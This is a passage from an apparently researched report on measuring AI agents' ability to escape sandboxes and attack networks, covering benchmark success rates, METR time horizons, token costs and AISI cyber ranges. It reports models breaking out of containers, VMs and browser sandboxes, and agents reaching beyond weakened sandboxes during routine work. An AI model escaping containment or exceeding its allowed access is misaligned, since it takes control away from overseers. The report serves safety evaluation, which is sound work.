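Marchand and colleagues count runs that crash the sandbox as failures, because in real use a crash would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. This is sensible for estimating danger, but it makes skill harder to judge. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 59 of its 90 attempts, and the total would rise to 79 if every run that crashed would otherwise have succeeded. Its success rate on sturdier sandboxes could therefore be anywhere from 66% to 88%. For Mythos Preview, the range is 84% to 100%. The top of each range is generous, since an agent may crash a sandbox because it is bad at the task.

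Crashes also make the token curves harder to interpret at large budgets. On the harder tasks, the new models' success rates stopped rising as the budget grew, but the researchers consider this inconclusive as evidence that extra tokens had stopped helping. No number of tokens helps after a crash, and half of the crashes came within about the first 11% of the transcript, so much of the 100 million-token budget was unusable in those runs.

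Mythos Preview's 100% score also depends on it getting a fresh sandbox for each attempt, even after a crash. Seven of its ten attempts on the level 4 tasks ended in a crash. If an operator had investigated the first crash and kept the agent switched off, its chance of getting out would have been closer to 30% than 100%.

Refusal-like wording appeared in 36% of GPT-5.5's attempts, mostly because the model was declining to continue after a crash, in a sandbox that no longer worked. Readers of the statistics could also mistake this for the reluctance GPT-5.2 showed. Models left in a broken sandbox often tried to tell the evaluators what had happened.

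### What the study records about speed

Marchand and colleagues publish the number of messages in each run, along with estimated human times, tokens and costs. Most successful runs in the first round took fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of the successes by GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 took over 100. So a long run does not mean the agent is stuck, and an evaluator who stopped every run at 25 messages would have missed some escapes.

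The researchers also logged how many minutes each run took, but they used these times to check that the runs had gone properly, not to compare the models. GPT-5.4 Pro's attempts lasted 509 minutes on average, about eight and a half hours, mainly because of errors in OpenAI's service. Ranking the models by time would have made it look very slow for reasons unrelated to its ability to escape.

Nobody monitored the agents, so the results cannot show how many escapes someone could have interrupted. The closest thing to detection was the rule about crashes. The token counts may also overstate how much work an escape needs, because the scaffold was simple and had no lasting memory or planning tools.

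### Other tests

Few other tests measure the same thing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, counts six papers on escape and related benchmarks and gives break-out rate as the outcome for the whole group, though some of the six measure other things. RedCode, with more than 4,000 test cases, examines whether models will run or write risky code. SandboxEval checks whether the evaluators' own test software leaks data or allows unwanted network access when it runs model-written code. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested propensity instead in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They gave Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes, and recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

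Two reports from 2026 describe escapes from environments other than containers. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped from an ordinary virtual machine after hours of work with little human help, but did not escape from a more hardened one. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra escaped from a hardened web browser's sandbox in an assessment led by experts. These reports show that escapes are no longer limited to containers with planted, well-known weaknesses. However, they are demonstrations without a fixed set of tasks and repeated attempts, so they cannot give a success rate or support a comparison between models.

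Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a public test that runs on UK AISI's software, does include elapsed times. It has 15 challenges: eight escapes, three that involve sending data out past network filters, and four that involve finding hidden passwords and keys. Its standard for an escape is stricter than SandboxEscapeBench's because the agent has to write a file outside the container, rather than only read one.

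The published results cover three models on seven of the escapes. All three passed the same five challenges and failed the same two, so their scores are identical. Their times are not:

| Model | Escapes passed | Total time for the five passes | Slowest pass | Total tokens for the five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 7 | 4 min 17 s | 1 min 33 s | about 524,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 7 | 12 min 13 s | 8 min 44 s | about 1.38 million |
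| GPT-5 | 5 of 7 | 39 min 35 s | 23 min 11 s | about 1.63 million |

GPT-5 took about nine times as long as GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model. Inspect Evals had not yet tested any model without hints, so these times mostly show how quickly a model can carry out a method suggested to it. A small model that writes little before it acts has an advantage at this, but it might lose that advantage if it had to find the weakness itself. The times therefore don't show that GPT-4o mini is the more dangerous model. Each model also has only one time per challenge, so the variation between runs is unknown.

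In one of the two shared failures, the container lacked software that the intended solution needs, so that failure may not reflect the models' ability. SandboxEscapeBench's reference solutions guard against that problem.

Ranking models by tokens used can give a different order from ranking them by time. On one challenge, GPT-5 used 73,000 tokens and took 2 minutes 25 seconds, while GPT-4o mini used 280,000 tokens and finished in 1 minute 33 seconds.

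The times still help an operator judge whether staff could intervene before an agent escapes. In the earlier example, staff needed ten minutes from the start of an attempt to detect it and shut the agent down. Of the 15 successful escapes here, 14 took less than ten minutes.

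## How do time horizons turn success rates into hours of human work?

A success rate depends on which tasks evaluators put in a test. Adding ten easy tasks raises every model's score without making any model more capable. A time horizon avoids part of this problem by measuring how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability. METR introduced the method in March 2025, and other groups have since applied it to hacking. Nobody seems to have published a time horizon for containment tasks alone. SandboxEscapeBench can't support a reliable one because it has too few tasks and most of them are too short.

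### Timing people and fitting a curve

The method starts with timing skilled people on a set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's published data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They count 228 tasks in METR's set, in 79 families of related tasks. Each task's time is typically based on about four attempts, and METR averages only the successful ones.

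METR combines people's times on a task using the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n times. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than it affects the ordinary average. If two people take 20 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 40 minutes and the ordinary average is 50. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable set of times and used an expert's value.

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. They have less background knowledge of a task than someone who does it in their own job, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would take at work. It compares them to the times of a new employee or a freelance contractor.

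METR then runs the agent several times on each task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff look for runs in which the model earned a pass by exploiting the scoring program, and correct the marks. The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t),

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. If t is in minutes, α is the logarithm of the odds on a one-minute task, and β is the amount by which that logarithm falls each time the human time doubles. The fitting procedure picks the α and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. This is the curve from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities, with the logarithm of human time in place of an item's difficulty.

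Suppose that the fit gives α = 4 and β = 0.8. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) = 4 / 0.8 = 5, and t is 32 minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (4 − 1.39) / 0.8, or about 3.27, and t is about 10 minutes. The same curve gives a chance of success for any other length of task:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
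| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 79% |
| 32 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 33% |
| 4 hours | 9% |

This invented model has a time horizon of 32 minutes at a 50% chance of success and 10 minutes at 80%, so a horizon means little without its probability. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. If β is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons always differ by the same factor and double at the same rate.

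A 99% horizon would be more useful to someone who needs reliability, but in this example it would be 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and it is hard to time people accurately on such tasks.

### What the hours mean

The hours in a horizon measure how difficult tasks are, not how long the model takes or how long someone can safely leave it unsupervised. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and often write a program all at once. At the 50% horizon they fail half the time, and the method does not measure the damage a failed run does.

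The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts work as a long task only if it is a single, connected piece. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. Similarly, an agent that spent days trying a thousand quick ways out of a sandbox would not have done a long task, even if the last attempt worked.

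### From one hour to 27

METR's first results showed that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

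If a horizon doubles every d months, its value after m months is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d),

where H₀ is the starting value. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and one of 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten. Growth from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or 17 months at the faster pace. Twenty months had passed, so the figures roughly agree, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

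METR needed new tasks because the models were getting too good for the old ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success curve crosses 50%. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few failures. Cotra, who works at METR, gives an example from March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

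The long tasks also had the weakest human data. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them. The enlargement still lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit of the test. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

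By June, METR's tests could no longer put an upper bound on the capabilities of the model being tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and judged that it was roughly in line with the trend. A small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported that judgement, so a measurement meant to be independent relied partly on the developer's own information.

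The new tasks make it hard to compare November's 27 hours with older figures. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. The November result is close to her January forecast, so progress may have been slower than she expected in March, or the new tasks may be harder for models than older tasks of the same length.

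The 27-hour figure also applies only to work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can check whether an agent has escaped from a sandbox, so poor judgement is a weak reason to expect slow progress at containment tasks.

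### Cyber time horizons

UK AISI applies the same method to a set of cyber tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. It focuses on the 80% horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Over a third of the tasks have times measured from experts, and the rest have estimated times.

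In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month doubling time does not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI refitted the trend with one model left out at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the doubling time for software, which AISI calculates from METR's data as 4.2 months for the 80% horizon over about the same period.

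All these cyber figures depend on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A fixed limit makes old and new models comparable, and it makes the newest models fail sometimes, which is necessary for calculating a horizon. If a model passes every task, a larger α always fits the results better, and the curve stays above 80% at every length in the test. AISI reports that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate horizons.

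Even with the limit, the test is nearly too easy to measure these models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The upper ends of both models' confidence intervals are very high because the tasks are too short to show where the models would begin to fail.

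An attacker would not have to stop at 2.5 million tokens, and AISI says this limit and its simple scaffold both understate what models can do. The limit probably also understates the growth in time horizons, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. But a model that does the same work with fewer tokens would get a longer horizon under the limit even if it could do nothing new.

A larger token budget can lengthen a model's time horizon considerably. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, an article in The Decoder, describes a study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each had a 50% horizon of about three hours. Raising the budget to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5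 hours.

That is about a 3.4-fold increase, or 1.76 doublings. Lyptus found that horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens raised the horizon by about as much as ten months of progress on the trend.

| Estimate | Tasks | Probability | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | Mostly software | 50% | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 3.6 months | 10 times |
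| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Cyber | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. A single Lyptus study gives two doubling times, and the one for the more recent period is much shorter. The pace has quickened in every group's results, but a forecast for the next year still depends heavily on how far back the forecaster looks.

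### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could bend but not fall:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂(t)),

where f converts human time into difficulty for AI and is the same for every model. They found f close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes three.

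A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes. The step from 30 minutes to five hours is also tenfold and looks the same size on METR's chart, but it requires a much larger gain in ability.

The statisticians also built a more detailed version. It gives each task its own difficulty, allows tasks in the same family to resemble each other, and allows repeated runs by one model on one task to tend to end the same way. The last allowance was important because 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

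They tested whether their curves were better or merely more flexible by dividing the task families into five groups, fitting the curves to four, predicting the results in the fifth, and repeating this for each group. Both versions scored better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the three methods gave nearly the same curves.

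So the reanalysis changes the early part of METR's chart more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their second version gives each model a general ability score, which is not in units of time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how models rank and improve at software tasks, even where its hours are wrong.

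In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated task difficulty from models' results alone and compared it with the logarithm of METR's human times. A straight line explained 81% of the variation. This doesn't rule out the flat stretch, because METR's tasks range from seconds to more than a day, and a straight line can fit that range well overall while missing a flat section in the middle.

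*BRIDGE* also estimates human times for tasks that nobody has timed, using only how well models do on them. It finds that time horizons double about every six months, which roughly agrees with METR's earlier results. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because *BRIDGE* used METR's human times to convert task difficulty into hours.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight-line relationship should continue for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off somewhere beyond 30 hours, a modest improvement in the models could raise horizons sharply, and if it rises steeply, horizons could stall while the models keep improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units, in the way that a degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth anywhere on the scale. On this view, the exponential growth is in the time tasks take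 humans, and the data don't establish that capability itself is growing exponentially.

The broader objection matters little to an operator who only needs to know whether a model can get past a particular sandbox. It is more serious for anyone who wants to claim that one model is twice as dangerous as another because its time horizon is twice as long.

### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if each human time were exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in these times included, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

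Averaging only the successful attempts also introduces a bias, because it leaves out people who gave up on a task that was evidently hard for them. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A uniform error would not affect them, because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that varies with task length would bias the growth estimate. For instance, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. Recent horizons would then be too short relative to early ones, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

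An operator can therefore trust the doubling time more than the number of hours. But a decision about a particular sandbox usually depends on what a model can do now, and the hours would be more useful for that.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

The best-known complaint about time horizons is that people read too much into them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

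METR rejects that reading. Its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, with complete instructions and a definite test of success. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

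*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap using what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derives from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those multiples are rough, because Naam extrapolated the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than using horizons measured by METR. The conversion may account for part of the gap. But METR's own findings on messy work give reason to expect a large gap, and only an error of more than tenfold would explain most of it.

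METR has also answered criticism of the exponential curve. For models released up to March 2025, it found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the data show no slowdown yet. Without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where growth will stop. This is a sound reason for not predicting that point, but it does not show that growth will continue.

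### Too few tasks for a containment horizon

Time horizons differ so much between kinds of work that a horizon measured on one kind may not apply to containment. AISI's cyber tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, and the institute says they cover only some of the abilities that real attacks need. A model could be strong at those tasks and mediocre at escaping a container, or the reverse.

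SandboxEscapeBench has the time estimates and repeated attempts that the method requires, but it has only 18 tasks, compared with METR's 228, and none of its estimates exceeds two hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of its attempts at the hardest level, so the data could show little more than that its 50% horizon is probably above two hours. METR and AISI had the same problem with much longer tasks.

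More attempts at the same tasks would help only a little, because a model's repeated runs on one task mostly end the same way, both in the first escape results and in METR's data. An evaluator therefore learns much less about the effect of task length from 90 attempts at 18 tasks than from 90 attempts at 90 different tasks.

The six tasks at levels 1 and 2 should each take a professional less than half an hour, and most are probably so short that human time hardly predicts how difficult they are for AI. This weak relationship was found in software tasks and may not hold for escapes, but human time also predicted the escape results poorly, at least among the harder tasks.

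A model's time horizon is meaningful only if the time a task takes humans predicts whether the model can do it. When METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, it found only a low correlation between human time and model success, and questioned whether a time horizon made sense there.

Even a well-measured 50% horizon would be an odd warning level for a sandbox, since most operators would worry long before an agent had an even chance of escaping. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon for any probability. In the invented example above, the model with a 32-minute horizon at 50% has a 10% chance of success on tasks of about three and a half hours and a 1% chance on tasks of about 29 hours. An agent with many attempts might eventually succeed even at such low odds. But these figures come from the far end of the curve, where an evaluator would have few successes to check them against.

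Longer containment tasks would remove some of these difficulties. Escapes that take agents hours, like the virtual-machine escape that Trail of Bits describes, suggest that such tasks are possible. But evaluators would have to find several specialists in container and virtual-machine security and pay each to spend a day or more on every task. Even AISI, which has a cyber testing programme, has only a few measured human times for its six longest tasks.

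## How much time, computation and money does the model itself use?

Time horizons do not measure how long a model takes, and few evaluators publish that figure. In the most detailed recent example, one OpenAI model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to reach its goal in a simulated company network built by UK AISI. For most other tests, evaluators report tokens, steps or dollars, which are easier to compare between laboratories but harder to compare with the minutes or hours that a security team has.

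### Where the minutes go

The elapsed time of a single agent is roughly

T = W / s + U + Q,

where W is the number of tokens the model writes, s is the number it writes per second, U is the time its tools take to run, and Q is the time it loses waiting for the service or repeating failed requests. Take an agent that writes 300,000 tokens and whose tools run for 40 minutes. At 50 tokens per second the writing takes 100 minutes and the whole attempt takes 140. If the provider moves the same model to hardware that writes 150 tokens per second, the attempt takes 73 minutes. The time has nearly halved, though the model is no more skilled. It has not fallen to a third, because the tools run no faster.

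Q can be larger than everything else, as it was in GPT-5.4 Pro's container-escape attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let each request run for up to 90 minutes and repeated any attempt that reached the limit. Repeating attempts keeps service faults out of the scores, but an attacker using the same service would have lost the time spent on the abandoned attempts. An elapsed time is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator also reports how they treated such attempts.

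The formula fails when an agent divides its work among several copies of itself. If eight copies each work for ten minutes at the same time, the attempt takes ten minutes but uses 80 minutes of model time and costs about eight times as much as one copy's work. A short elapsed time can therefore result from a large budget as well as from a fast model.

A long run may reflect mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was and then install it. It sent the question to the wrong person and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions with nothing installed. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one.

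### What tokens, steps and dollars leave out

Token counts do not depend on s or Q, which is a good reason to prefer them. But an all-inclusive count, such as the one McFadyen and colleagues use, covers text the model reads as well as text it writes, and an agent typically rereads its history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the total the model has read after n steps is

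1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2.

The total is 1.3 million tokens after 50 steps and 5.1 million after 100, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the tokens. Growth slows once the scaffold replaces older history with a summary, which it did in these experiments when the history reached 130,000 tokens. An agent that uses half as many tokens as another may have done less work, or its scaffold may summarise earlier.

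The number of tokens used per hour also varies. McFadyen and colleagues converted other evaluators' limits into tokens to compare them. A limit of 3.3 hours on one software benchmark came to about 7.3 million tokens, or 2.2 million an hour. The OpenAI model in AISI's test used about 4.7 million an hour, judging by its median time and token count.

A score at a fixed token limit partly measures the limit. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by estimating how fast the success rate is still rising at the largest budget B:

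g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where y is the success rate in per cent and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A rise from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million gives a g of about 10. On a set of 71 hacking challenges with a limit of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still gaining at least one point per tenfold increase.

In four of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. The hacking challenges showed one of the two largest reductions. A simple average can hide this progress when the newer model also solves harder tasks. For example, an old model might solve five easy tasks with a million tokens each, while its successor solves them with half a million each and also solves five hard tasks with five million each. The successor's average is 2.75 million tokens per solved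 task, nearly three times the old model's, although it needs half as many on every task that both can solve. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved, and found similar reductions. Average time per solved task can mislead in the same way.

Prices differ far more than token counts do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the two open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

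A success costs more on average than a single run if some runs fail. If each run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends an average of c / p dollars per success. At $85 per run and a success rate of three in ten, each success costs about $283. If no run ever succeeds, the money is wasted, even at $1.19 per run.

### Steps and tokens on AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators test multi-step attacks. AISI's first two are The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network, and Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The Last Ones has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Each step is a milestone that may take an agent many actions, so these steps differ from the ones that Wang and colleagues count.

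AISI gives each model up to 100 million tokens per run and plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete run, in April 2026. In May, AISI tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. The table also includes the later Zero Energy range and gives Wilson intervals, as in the container-escape results.

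| Range | Model | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

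On the first two ranges, the models started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and were not penalized for setting off alerts. The results therefore apply to an attacker who is already inside a small, weakly protected network that nobody is actively defending.

The rise from three complete runs to six could be due to chance, since the intervals overlap widely. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which the first version could not, and that makes a real improvement more likely.

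Counting steps measures partial progress. Opus 4.6 never completed all 32 steps but averaged 16, while the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Step counts also include the runs that fail. When only three runs in ten finish, there is no median completion time, and averaging the three successful times leaves out the seven runs in which the model used up its budget or got stuck.

But steps are not equally hard, and a model that gets through the early ones using few tokens may get no further. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from the curve whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

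The curves are less certain at high token budgets. For some older models, AISI has 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five that go up to 100 million. Even 100 million tokens may not be enough, since the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off before the limit, with an average that was high but short of full completion, while three of the five models they examined were still improving.

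### A range with automated defences

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range's defences include endpoint protection, software on each computer that looks for malicious activity and tries to block it. The models started with a connection to the network but no login to its main systems. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

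GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models differed in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, or about 2.8 times as long and 2.6 times as much. Faster servers could explain the shorter time but not the lower cost, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably did less work per success, unless its price per token was much lower.

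The median may still understate the danger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who starts many copies at once needs only one of them to finish. With N independent copies, there is an even chance that at least one has succeeded by the time at which a single copy would have succeeded with probability

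1 − 0.5^(1/N).

For 12 copies that probability is 5.6%, so the first success would usually come at the fast end of the range of times. Running 12 copies for as long as the fastest run took would cost roughly $600. The calculation assumes that the copies don't interfere with one another or cause someone to shut them all down.

The times were measured on Zero Energy's network, which had defenses and alarms but no security staff. The endpoint software could block an action, but nobody investigated why it had done so, and neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents.

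A mistake in the network's set-up also made the task easier than AISI had intended by giving the models a better starting position, and AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation. Zorz adds that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most organisations' networks. But AISI thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The 15.4 hours might therefore underestimate the time needed to attack an ordinary company's network, or overestimate the time a well-equipped attacker would need.

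AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

### How soon others can repeat a result

A run's cost matters more once anyone can obtain a model capable of it. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed similarly to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges. AISI treats the seven-month gap on ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

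The estimate compares success rates and steps, not speed. It indicates when cheaper and less controlled models will be able to do the same things, but not how long they will take to do them. At the estimated pace, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump that large.

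Attackers have started to use open models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, helped by "cheap, capable open models" and by illegal resellers of access to other models. The agency said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which success rates on hard tasks would not have revealed.

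### Agents against professionals and competition teams

In comparisons between AI agents and people, timing often starts and stops at different points for the two groups, so their times may not be directly comparable even though both are measured in elapsed time.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in which the research group Palisade entered AI agents. The first, in March 2025, had 20 challenges and lasted 48 hours. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 and finished 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd. Faster teams ranked higher when scores were equal, so only speed separated those four agents. The four were about as fast as the best human teams, whose members attributed their own speed to years of competition experience.

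These times leave out preparation. The developers of the 20th-placed agent had spent about 500 hours designing it, and the developer of the 33rd-placed one had spent 17. The organisers had also picked challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine. In the second competition, about two thirds of the challenges required contact with other machines. The best agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges and finished 859th of 8,129 teams. One of Palisade's agents, which its developers had not designed to contact other machines, solved 5 of the 62, after solving 19 of 20 in the first competition.

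Petrov and Volkov used the second competition to estimate a 50% time horizon of about one hour. They measured human time from when a participant first opened a challenge to when they submitted the answer. That includes meals, sleep and work on other challenges, so the actual work probably took less than an hour.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a more realistic comparison, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers recruited ten professionals to look for weaknesses, with permission, and gave the same job to several AI agents. One agent, ARTEMIS, was a scaffold the researchers had built, in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents. The professionals agreed to work for at least ten hours and had access for four days. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers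 scored only the first ten.

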